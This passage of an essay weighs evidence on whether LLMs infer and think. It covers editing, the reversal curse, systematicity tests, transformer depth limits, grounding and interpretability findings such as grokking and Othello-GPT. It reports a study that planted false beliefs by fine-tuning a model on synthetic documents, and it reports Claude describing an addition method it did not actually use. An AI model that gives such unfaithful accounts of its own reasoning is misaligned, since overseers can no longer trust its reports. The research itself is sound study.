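The failed edits don't establish that the models can't infer. An edit may overwrite the link between "Messi plays for" and a team without changing whatever the model uses to answer other questions about him. Such an edit is closer to the electrodes than to a reason. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) proposes that the unwanted side effects of edits come mainly from correlations between the network's internal representations. If so, an edit spreads to whatever the network represents similarly, whether or not it follows logically.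 Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026 (*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*).

### Facts that work in only one direction

After ordinary training, a model can also fail to draw obvious conclusions from what it learned. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Thirty facts always had the name first and another 30 always had the description first, with each fact written in 30 different wordings. They then asked the model about the facts in both directions.

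| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

When the question reversed the order, the right name was no more probable than a random one. A similar effect appeared with real celebrities. GPT-4 named the parent of a famous person 79% of the time. Given one of the parents it had named, it identified the famous child only 33% of the time, even when one correct answer in ten attempts counted as success.

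This is how a one-way association would behave. But if someone states the fact during the conversation, GPT-4 can easily reverse it, so the failure may lie in retrieving the fact rather than in reasoning from it. To infer who directed the film, a model must first recall the sentence about Daphne Barrington, and it may be able to do that only from her name. People have similar trouble reciting the alphabet backwards, though they know which letter comes before which.

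Two ways of reducing the problem both change the training. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks instead of only continuing text, got about 80% right on a reversed task where Meta's Llama got none right. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved their answers to reversed questions. These results fit the view that only retraining changes what a model has learned, but they also show that the problem depends on how the model was trained.

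Training sometimes leads a model to conclusions that the data never states. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned LLMs on scattered examples and then asked what they had in common. One model trained only on distances between an unnamed city and other cities could then say that the city was Paris and answer questions about it. Others trained only on the results of individual coin flips could say whether the coin was biased. Models trained only on pairs of numbers could define the function that connected them and calculate its inverse. They did this without writing out any reasoning or seeing examples in the prompt, although the ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models.

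Extinction and counterconditioning don't explain this well, because each strengthens or weakens a particular link, and no training example linked the unnamed city to the word "Paris". A defender of association could answer that training made the network's representation of the unnamed city resemble its representation of Paris, so that it inherited the associations of Paris. That hypothesis is reasonable, but it requires a considerably more sophisticated kind of association than the one that produces nausea even after an explanation.

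### Planting a false belief

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model applies a new claim in other contexts and whether it keeps the claim when someone argues against it. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B false claims, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared a persuasive prompt, an editing method called AlphaEdit, and fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

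To test how far the claim's influence spread, the researchers gave the model tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it, such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at a given temperature. Both the prompt and the documents affected these answers, but AlphaEdit mostly didn't. In one case, a model trained to accept a false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

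The oven code is weak evidence of inference because the documents probably included recipes that said 450°F. An LLM wrote the documents from a detailed description of a world where the claim was true, including some of the claim's implications. The budget and the planets are better evidence because they are several steps from the claim, though the documents could have covered some of those steps too.

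In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the false claim over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim. Models trained on the documents usually maintained it, except for some of the most blatant falsehoods, and often tried to change Claude's mind.

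Extra reasoning didn't help either. The researchers planted false claims in a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, and had it write up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. In one chain of thought, the model mentioned that 350°F was common advice but still settled on the false figure of 450°F. Models rarely reversed a conclusion they had reached early in their reasoning.

This resembles the lutefisk case, in which telling someone the truth doesn't remove the reaction. But a rational person who had read 40,000 documents about baking at 450°F wouldn't change their mind after four rounds of argument either, while someone with only a stranger's word for it probably would, as the prompted models did. Strength of association predicts the same results, because thousands of documents should create a strong link and a single prompt a weak one. A model might also give in because its opponent is insistent.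 An experimenter could separate these explanations by comparing a good argument with a bad one delivered just as insistently. If the model is responding to reasons, the good argument should change its answer more often.

The false law of gravity gives association more support. A model trained on this law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Each request apparently brought up different material, and the model didn't detect the conflict. People can also hold two inconsistent beliefs for years, but someone with both in mind would normally notice the conflict.

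### A difference of degree

Buckner thinks inference is a refined form of association, with no sharp line between the two. A lioness learns from experience which scenes are safe, and she can recognise that a giraffe is dangerous on firm ground but not in deep sand. If that is inference, proving that LLMs associate doesn't show that they fail to infer.

Gottlieb and colleagues reply that the line needn't be perfectly sharp, as long as every direct way of changing an LLM is a form of extinction or counterconditioning. But the lioness would fail their test too, since nobody can explain to her that the sand is too shallow today. The test would classify her judgement as associative, whereas Buckner counts it as an inference, so the test can't be used to refute him. Gottlieb and colleagues aren't contradicting themselves, because they cite Buckner's account against Stoljar and Zhang without accepting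 it. But someone who does accept it has no reason to accept their conclusion about LLMs.

Even if Buckner is right, the difference can be large enough to measure. A system is further from mere association if it can use more kinds of new information without fresh experience, and if its answers change more exactly as that information implies. On this scale, the lioness who needs a kick to learn about shallow sand ranks some way below a person who needs only a warning. A language model may not have a single position on the scale. GPT-4 could reverse a fact it had just read, but often failed to reverse one it had learned in training.

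## Requirements on architecture and grounding

An architectural test examines a machine's design, rather than its answers, for a feature that every thinker must have according to some theory of thought. If the feature is necessary, a machine without it can't be thinking, however well it talks or solves problems. Finding the feature is weaker evidence that a machine is thinking, because many things that don't think may have it too. Critics of LLMs have mostly proposed that thought requires structured symbols, enough steps of computation, or contact with the world.

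### Structured symbols

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thinkers need representations made of parts, as sentences are made of words. They began from the fact, which they called systematicity, that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Someone who had memorised a phrasebook might know one of these sentences and not the other, but people's thoughts don't have such gaps.

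Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this by supposing that we think in an inner language. The thought that John loves Mary combines symbols for John, Mary and loving, and a mind that has those symbols and a rule for combining them can also build the reverse thought. They then presented neural networks with a dilemma:

- If a network's states have no such parts, it might have one of the two thoughts without the other. Training could make it systematic, but nothing in its design explains why thinkers always are.
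- If its states do have such parts, and its processing responds to them, the network is only one way of building a symbol system, as a set of transistors is another.

The dilemma was about which theory explains human thought. In a test of whether a machine is thinking, the second possibility counts in the machine's favor, because a network that implements a symbol system meets the requirement.

What it means to have parts is also less obvious than it seems. Suppose a network represents John by the numbers (2, 1) and Mary by (1, 3). It encodes "X loves Y" by adding Y's numbers to X's, and then subtracting Y's from X's.

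| Thought | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | (3, 4) | (1, −2) |
| Mary loves John | (3, 4) | (−1, 2) |

Neither John's numbers nor Mary's appear in the table. But if you add a row's two pairs and halve the result, you get the lover's numbers, and if you subtract the second pair from the first and halve, you get the loved one's. This is a simple case of a method that Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that parts which aren't physically present can't cause anything. However, a network could use the numbers in the table to answer differently depending on who loves whom, and that seems to be what matters for thinking.

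### New combinations of known words

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether networks become systematic in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). They invented a small language of commands called SCAN, in which verbs such as "jump" and "walk" combine with words such as "left", "twice" and "after". The networks had to translate each command into a series of actions. For example, "jump after walk left twice" means turn left, walk, turn left, walk, jump.

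According to *Transcoding compositionally* (2019), SCAN has 20,910 examples, which Lake and Baroni divided into training and test sets in three ways. One division was random. Another kept the longest action sequences for the test. In the third, the network was trained on "jump" only in isolation and on the other verbs in many combinations, then tested on commands like "jump twice".

A person who learns a new verb, "to dax", immediately knows what "dax twice" means. The experiments used recurrent networks, an older design that reads one word at a time. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports almost perfect scores on the random division of the data and very poor scores on the other two divisions. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) reports an average of 100% on the random division and 12.5% on one that required the network to learn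 a systematic rule.

*Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) links the failure with "jump" to the network's representation of the new verb, which didn't resemble its representations of the known verbs. A network that has met "jump" only in isolation has little evidence that it works like "walk". So the follow-up used words that the network had seen in many combinations and left only particular phrases, such as "jump around right", out of training. The networks showed more signs of systematic generalisation, but the researchers still concluded that the networks had not learned the rules.

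SCAN is an imperfect test, too. In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) had networks translate SCAN's actions back into commands and found that success in one direction didn't guarantee success in the other.

In 2023, Lake and Baroni reported in *Nature* that they had got much better results by changing the training. They trained a transformer on a long series of tiny invented languages, each with a few examples and some questions. The words changed meaning from one language to the next, so memorising meanings was useless, and the network had to work out what each word meant and combine it with the others.

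Lake and Baroni compared their new network with 25 people on a similar task, in which nonsense words stood for coloured circles or for operations such as repeating a circle three times. People gave exactly the right answer about 81% of the time and the network about 82%. The close match is partly by design, because Lake and Baroni had also trained the network to make typical human errors. GPT-4 scored at most 58%, depending on how they presented the task. But the new network still failed when SCAN required longer sequences than those it had been trained on.

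This makes systematicity a poor candidate for an architectural test, because a tester can't tell from the design whether a machine has it. Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that they predicted this, since nothing in the design guarantees systematicity. But a machine meets the requirement if it is systematic, even if its design didn't guarantee that.

Newer LLMs are harder to assess with SCAN because its commands have been public for years. In 2022, Zhou and colleagues already got an OpenAI model to solve at least 99% of SCAN's length test, with only 14 worked examples, by having it split each command into smaller ones. Puzzle games are more informative about models from 2026. GPT-6 Astra did well on ARC-AGI-3, whose later levels build on earlier ones, but Claude Opus 5 struggled with an unfamiliar combination of rules in a Witness game. Leading models can evidently recombine what they know, though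 perhaps not as dependably as people do.

Some theories require a built-in rule as well as structured symbols. Gottlieb and colleagues explain that, for Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, a rule is built into a mind if it would describe every relevant step the mind took in a world without slips. A machine could have such a rule and seldom follow it, or usually act as the rule prescribes without having it. To apply this test, you would have to know which of the machine's departures from the rule were slips, which you couldn't learn from its design or its score.

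### The number of steps in one answer

Suppose you have some facts and a list of rules, such as "if A and B, then C" and "if C and D, then E", and want to know whether Z follows. You can't use the second rule until you have established C. In the hardest puzzles of this kind, the number of steps you have to take one after another seems to grow with the number of rules.

A transformer passes its input through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at the same time, but it has to wait for the layer below. A model with 100 layers therefore does 100 rounds of work before it produces a token. A longer puzzle increases the work in each round without adding rounds.

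Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a circuit of fixed depth can imitate any transformer that answers in one pass. Each gate in the circuit checks whether at least, or at most, a certain number of its inputs are on. The problems that such circuits can solve with a reasonable number of gates form a class called TC⁰, so a transformer that answers in one pass can't solve problems outside that class.

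Most computer scientists believe that an ordinary computer can efficiently solve some problems outside TC⁰, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer can perfectly solve the if-then puzzles, systems of linear equations, or a general form of planning in one pass once the problems are large enough.

The proof assumes limited precision: the number of bits in each number inside the network may grow only with the logarithm of the input's length, so squaring the length doubles the bits. Real models have a stricter limit because they use a fixed number of bits. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) proves a similar limit on what transformers can compute, even with far greater precision than anyone could use in practice.

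The more important restriction is "long enough", because the theorem doesn't specify the length at which a particular model must fail. A hundred layers may be enough for any puzzle a person would have the patience to write down.

Writing out intermediate steps lifts the limit, because the network runs through all its layers again for each token it writes. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can do 100,000 rounds of work in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal noted that their proof doesn't cover a model that can read its own output, and they went on to study that case in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). A few written steps add little, but if the number of steps can grow as a polynomial of the input's length, such as its square, a transformer can in principle solve every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

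The content of those steps matters. If the extra text were fixed in advance, like a row of dots, the network could process all of it in one pass and would gain no extra rounds of sequential computation. So a model that reliably solved if-then puzzles too long for a single pass would have to be carrying intermediate results in what it wrote, though not necessarily in a form a reader would recognise. That would be good evidence that the model used its chain of thought to solve the puzzles.

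A model's ability to carry out a long series of steps would be weak evidence that it was thinking, since a spreadsheet can do the same. A limit on how many steps the model can carry out in one pass doesn't show that it isn't thinking, either. Inferring "Moby Dick is a mammal" from "Moby Dick is a whale" takes one step, and people who need paper for a long puzzle can still think without it. Under the working definition, whether a process counts as thinking depends on why one state follows another, and there is no minimum number of steps.

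### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a machine could mean anything except to the people who read them. He called this the symbol grounding problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells his main example, in which someone tries to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every string of characters they look up leads only to more characters. Unlike Searle with his Chinese room, Harnad thought engineers could solve the problem by linking a machine's symbols to what its sensors detect.

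The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A clever octopus that knows no English taps the underwater cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the castaways. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would eventually give itself away, for instance when asked how to build a coconut catapult, because it has no experience of such objects. They argued that nobody can learn what speakers mean from the form of their words alone.

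This version predicts that a system trained only on text must fail questions like the one about the catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that LLMs often give plausible answers to such questions. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the octopus has read only two people's messages whereas an LLM has read a great deal about catapults, but the prediction now looks doubtful.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also consider a stronger version, in which the castaways never notice the change. The octopus's messages still seem to mean nothing, except to the person who reads them. This version no longer predicts that the octopus will make a mistake, so no score on a behavioural test could refute it. The argument then depends on how far we trust our intuition about the octopus.

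### Thinkers without senses

Chalmers argues against the general claim that thinking requires having had senses. He describes a "pure thinker", a being that can think but has never been able to sense anything or form a mental image. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna described a similar case, a man who floats in the air without seeing or feeling anything, even his own limbs, and still knows that he exists. Chalmers' own example is an AI system with no inputs, which judges that one plus one is two and then proves that there are infinitely many primes.

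He argues that we can conceive of such a being without apparent contradiction, so we should accept it as possible unless somebody finds a reason why it isn't. One such reason would be that all concepts are partly made of sensory material. This is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two". Even if every human concept had a sensory basis, that would not show that every possible thinker's concepts must have one.

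Pure thinkers could think about numbers, logic, causes and themselves, but they could not fully grasp what red is. They also couldn't think about Barack Obama in the way we do without some connection to him, which language could provide. If a pure thinker could read, it could pick up his name, as most of us did, from people whose use of it goes back to him. So an LLM that could think might be able to think about Obama, while understanding "red" only in part.

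Someone convinced by Harnad's dictionary argument may not accept the first step of Chalmers' argument. They could say that the imagined AI system produces symbols for numbers but doesn't judge anything, and Chalmers' description of the system gives them no independent reason to think it does. His argument is more effective at shifting the burden of proof, because anyone who claims that thought requires senses has to explain what the senses contribute to the thought that one plus one is two.

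The argument from missing senses also applies less directly to the many current models that accept images and sound. But images and text both reach the network as series of numbers, and it isn't obvious why one series should supply meaning if the other can't. Chalmers mentions that versions of GPT-4 with and without images usually did about equally well on standard exams.

### Getting meaning from training

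Coelho Mollo and Millière think that critics have been looking for the wrong kind of grounding. Linking the word "dog" to a picture of a dog connects two representations, but doesn't explain how either comes to be about dogs. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network that learns to predict the recordings. The network would have extremely rich links between words and sensory data but, like an LLM, it would have only data that people had produced.

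On their account, a state must have the right connection to the thing itself. It must carry information about the thing, and evolution, learning or training must have selected it because it carries that information. Smoke carries information about fire but can't be mistaken, because nothing selected it for carrying that information. Evolution did select some neurons in the visual system because they carry information about edges, so a neuron of this kind that fires when there is no edge is in error. The account thus explains how a state can be right or wrong, which the working definition of thinking requires.

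LLMs might meet the first condition indirectly, because the people who wrote the training text were in contact with the world. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium and can still think about it, thanks to what others have said and written. For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning. Suppose a model says the capital of Australia is Sydney, people mark the answer as false, and training makes "Canberra" more likely. Training then tends to preserve internal states that carry information about the actual capital, because they lead to true answers.

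Coelho Mollo and Millière, summarising the final version of their paper in 2026, add more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough by itself. For example, a model that learns to predict the moves of a board game might come to track the positions of the pieces. They don't think a robot body would automatically help. A language model that merely passes commands to a robot gains nothing, but a system that learned perception and action together might acquire states that are about its surroundings.

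*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* objects that fine-tuning selects for answers that raters believe, whether or not they are true. If all the raters believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would favour "Sydney", and the model's states would represent people's beliefs about Australia rather than Australia itself. This problem is serious for training that depends on human ratings, but less so when a program checks a calculation or runs the model's code, because an incorrect answer then fails regardless of what anyone believes. The paper also argues that a system might understand something without having states that are about the world, so even a successful objection would not show that LLMs don't understand.

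Another objection is that the account attributes meaning to too many systems. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the 2026 summary, points out that engineers also adjust simple industrial controllers until they behave as they should. The internal states of a thermostat might then count as representing temperature. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, since they deny that meaningful states are enough for a mind. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the question of what we gain from grounding if it isn't evidence of understanding. Under the working definition, grounding supplies the first half of what thinking requires, but we would still need to find out why the machine moves from one state to another.

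Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, objects more broadly that any theory of grounding is itself a piece of language, so it can only add another description and can't produce the connection it describes. That is true, but we could still use such a theory to identify correctly which systems are grounded, just as we can use a theory of digestion to identify which animals digest their food.

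### "It only predicts the next word"

Many people skip these arguments and say that an LLM can't be thinking because it only predicts the next word. Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner, who named this the redescription fallacy, compare it to denying that a piano can produce harmony because it is just hammers hitting strings. The description of the piano is accurate, but it is at too low a level to mention harmony, so it doesn't show that the piano can't produce it.

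*A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2025) adds an analogy with evolution. Natural selection produced creatures that think by favouring whatever left more descendants, a simple standard by which one could call human beings "just next-child producers". The paper also cites theories that the brain itself works largely by predicting what it will sense next. Because of fine-tuning, it is often false that developers trained a chatbot only to predict text.

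The analogy with evolution shows that a simple objective can produce thinkers, but not that it usually does, since natural selection also produced organisms that don't think, such as moss. Hussain and colleagues accept that evolution may have offered better conditions for developing thought than a large collection of text does, and they leave open whether LLMs think.

Hussain and colleagues respond similarly to the claim that an LLM is "just a machine". If thinking is defined as something only humans can do, then LLMs don't think, but neither do chimpanzees, and we learn nothing from the definition about what either can do. A more moderate critic might demand unusually strong evidence because people are so quick to see minds in programs like ELIZA. They reply that people also have a long record of underestimating other animals, so bias could distort the verdict in either direction.

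A low-level description can be evidence that a higher-level capacity is missing if an argument connects the two. A full description of Block's machine shows that it only searches a list and copies, so no step could depend on what a sentence means. Merrill and Sabharwal used a fact about layers to prove that a single pass probably cannot solve certain problems. The statement "it predicts the next word" does not by itself provide such an argument.

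## Evidence from inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a trained network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field. Such research could in principle distinguish Block's lookup table from a thinker that gave exactly the same replies.

### Probing, steering and replacing

When a network processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its activity. Researchers study this activity in three main ways.

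The weakest evidence comes from a probe, a small classifier like the one that might read Maxi's belief from a network's activity. To look for the Golden Gate Bridge, researchers would record the activity for texts that mention the bridge and texts that don't, and train the probe to tell them apart. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

score = w · x + b

where x is the activity, w is a list of weights (one for each number in x) and b is a constant. A positive score means that the text mentions the bridge. Even if the probe works on new texts, the network may not use the information. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss a comparison with climate models. A classifier could detect jet streams in a climate model's numbers even if no variable in the program stood for a jet stream, and we wouldn't conclude that the program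 understood jet streams.

Steering means strengthening or weakening a pattern of activity to see how the output changes, as Lindsey did when he inserted the concept of bread. Steering shows that the pattern can affect the output, but not what the pattern normally does.

Researchers can test a more specific hypothesis by replacing one of the network's internal states. They guess what the state contributes to the answer, overwrite it with the state that a different input would have produced, and predict the new answer. A correct prediction is strong evidence if few other hypotheses would have led to the same prediction.

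In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic looked for meaningful patterns in Claude 3 Sonnet. Individual neurons rarely stand for one thing, probably because networks fit in more concepts than they have neurons by letting the patterns overlap. The researchers therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the activity from just a few items in a very large set of patterns, or features. They found millions of features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz use it to illustrate three criteria for a representation:

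- **Sensitivity.** The feature becomes active when the input is about the bridge, whether it uses the name, a description, another language or a photograph.
- **Specificity.** It is most active only for this bridge, so it doesn't stand for bridges or landmarks in general.
- **Causal use.** The network uses it to produce answers about the bridge, and this helps to explain why the answers are right.

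To test the third criterion, Templeton and colleagues set the feature to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, Claude replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." This shows that the feature can affect what Claude writes, but it is weak evidence that Claude normally uses the feature to work out, say, which city the bridge is in. A better test would be to replace the feature with the one for the Brooklyn Bridge and see whether the answer changes from San Francisco to New York.

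### From memorised sums to a rule

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out nearly everything that one small network did. They trained it to add modulo 113, where the numbers start again at 0 after 112. For example, 53 + 88 is 141, which is 28 more than 113, so the answer is 28. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible sums for training.

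The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

By then, the network was adding numbers by rotating around a circle. If 113 steps make a full turn, 53 steps are 168.8° and 88 steps are 280.4°. Together they make 449.2°, or one full turn plus 89.2°, which is the angle for 28. The network stores each number as the cosine and sine of its angle, and combines the angles A and B using two formulas from school trigonometry:

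cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

It then gives every possible answer a score, which is the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and the combined angle. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbour, 29, scores 0.998, so the two are hard to tell apart. The network therefore does the same calculation on five circles at once, with steps 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as large, and adds the scores. The table shows the scores for three possible answers to 53 + 88, if all five circles count equally.

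| Answer | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 29 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 36 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

On the first circle alone, 36 looks as good as 28, but the other circles rule it out.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing the contribution of any one of the five circles made the network significantly worse, while removing everything except those contributions made it slightly better. They also replaced the activity of 433 of its 512 neurons with values calculated from trigonometric formulas, and its accuracy didn't change.

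They then traced how the network had learned the rule. During the first 1,400 passes, it memorised the training sums, and removing the five circles' contributions harmed its answers little. Over the next 8,000 passes, removing them harmed its answers more and more, even on sums it had already memorised. The network was coming to rely on the rule, although its scores on both old and new sums had hardly changed. It started to do well on new sums only in the last phase, when it shed what it had memorised.

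The network moved from memorising sums to using the rule only when training included weight decay, which penalises large parameters, or something similar. The rule needed smaller parameters than the memorised sums did, so training favoured the rule once the network had found it. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise describes two kinds of circuit in the network, one that memorises and one that generalises.

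This is the clearest known case of a network moving from recalling answers to applying a rule. The researchers knew exactly which sums it had seen, could write down the rule it learned, and could measure how much it relied on that rule at each stage. For thousands of passes, its answers to the training sums stayed correct while its way of producing them changed, so no test on those sums could have revealed the change.

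But this network was tiny and had a single task, and analyzing it took a lot of manual work. Other networks may solve the same task differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changing the training settings produced a qualitatively different mechanism.

Failing to find a rule is also weak evidence that there isn't one. Researchers had thought that networks used a messier method for multiplication modulo a prime than for addition, because the patterns that explained addition didn't fit. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), they had used the wrong mathematical tool. Modulo 7, for instance, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. The networks in the study multiplied by adding exponents in this way, and the pattern was clear once the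 researchers looked for exponents.

### Tracking an unseen board

A thinker often has to keep track of things that change. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Emergent World Representations* using the board game Othello. On each turn, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. The researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from 20 million randomly generated games. They did not give it the rules or a picture of the board.

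Othello-GPT's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time in new games. Li and colleagues also picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained a version without any games that began with it. When tested on those games, this version predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time, so memorizing whole games can't explain its accuracy.

To find out whether the network was keeping track of the board, the researchers trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The table shows the probes' lowest error rate across the layers.

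| Network | Linear probe | More flexible probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network serves as a control because its activity still contains some information about the moves, and a sufficiently powerful probe could calculate the board from the moves by itself. The flexible probe did much worse on the untrained network than on the trained one, so most of the calculation must have happened inside the trained network.

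Li and colleagues then altered the activity so that the probe's output showed a disc of a different colour or a new disc, and compared the network's choices with the legal moves on the altered board. Altering the activity reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. For boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have seen those boards in training, so it must have been using its representation of the board to choose moves.

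The linear probes had failed because they were trained to distinguish black from white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda and others trained linear probes to distinguish "mine" from "yours" instead, and these were almost perfect. This makes sense because Othello-GPT predicts a move for whoever plays next, and which colour counts as "mine" changes every turn. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard found similar board representations in seven other language models that they trained on the game.

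However, Othello-GPT doesn't use its internal board for everything. Near the end of a game, when few squares are empty, it seems to rely less on the board and more on simpler cues. Beckmann and Queloz also cite work that found some neurons that follow narrow local rules, and others that track how far the game has gone and favour moves common at that stage.

### Good predictions from bad maps

A network can also predict well without a coherent representation of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues trained networks on directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks nearly always predicted a turn that a driver could make, even though they had not learned a coherent map of the streets.

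The researchers tested this by comparing routes. Two routes that end at the same place allow the same turns afterward, so a network that has learned the map should treat them alike. One network trained on random journeys scored 100% when the researchers considered only the next turn, but 50% when they considered longer sequences of turns. The map they reconstructed from the network's directions contained streets that don't exist and some that would have to pass over others.

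They also tested two versions of Othello-GPT by replacing some of its moves with other legal moves. The version trained on random games continued almost perfectly, but the one trained on championship games failed immediately, probably because experts seldom play random moves. In the championship version, the flexible probe had misread 9.4% of the squares, or about six of the 64 on the board. That low error rate could easily have passed for good evidence of a world model, yet the network failed when the game was unusual. This version was also trained on only about 112,000 games, so it isn't clear whether the problem was the kind of games or their number.

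In 2025, Vafa and other colleagues trained a network to predict the orbits of planets. Its predictions were accurate, but when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers didn't follow Newton's law of gravity. They used a program to find a formula that fitted those answers, and got different nonsensical laws from different samples.

This is good evidence that the network had not discovered Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it wasn't thinking. Kepler predicted orbits accurately without knowing the law of gravity, and he was certainly thinking. The taxi result is stronger evidence against thinking because the network's directions contradicted one another. Even a person with a wrong map would expect two routes to the same corner to end in the same place.

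### Tracing a single answer

Othello-GPT is far simpler than a chatbot. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper by Lindsey and other researchers at Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers. The researchers replaced parts of the network with a more readable approximation made of features, drew a diagram of how those features affected each other, and checked the diagram by altering the features in the original model.

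In one case, the researchers asked Claude to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The word "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". If Claude had only linked "Dallas" to "Austin", this replacement should not have produced "Sacramento". But the researchers also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so Claude apparently used both the two-step route through Texas and a shortcut.

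In another case, Claude was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and wrote a rhyming second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active before Claude began the second line, so it had not waited until the end of the line to look for a rhyme. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit", and when they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a line that led naturally to "green". Claude was therefore choosing words partly to lead up to a word it had not yet written, although its basic training had scored only its predictions of the next token.

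The researchers also traced how Claude added 36 and 59. One path estimated the answer at about 92, while another used the 6 and the 9 to work out that the last digit was 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools, in which you add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and add the tens. It had probably learned this explanation from people's descriptions of addition, and its own method from sums and their answers. This is a particularly clear case of an unfaithful explanation because the researchers could compare what Claude said with the computation itself, whereas the hint test only shows that an explanation leaves something out.

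### A rule or a bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues found that several LLMs did arithmetic using what they called a "bag of heuristics", rather than a general method or a memorised table. Many neurons each responded to a simple pattern, such as a sum that falls in a certain range, and made the matching answers more likely.

Adding 53 and 88 shows how such a bag of heuristics could work. Suppose one heuristic favours answers from 130 to 150, another favours answers ending in 1, and a third favours multiples of 3. Only 141 satisfies all three, so together they pick out the right answer even though none of them adds the numbers.

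The network that added modulo 113 also combined several partial answers, and Beckmann and Queloz observe that no single circle gave a reliable result. The more important difference between its method and a bag of heuristics is how widely each part applies. Every circle treats all 113 numbers in the same way, so the method works for sums that the network has never seen. A heuristic that covers only answers from 130 to 150 doesn't help with larger ones, and a set of such heuristics may leave gaps. If a network's errors cluster in those gaps, it is relying on the heuristics. Claude's two paths for 36 + 59 fall between a rule and a bag of heuristics, since the last-digit path is exact and the other is only an estimate.

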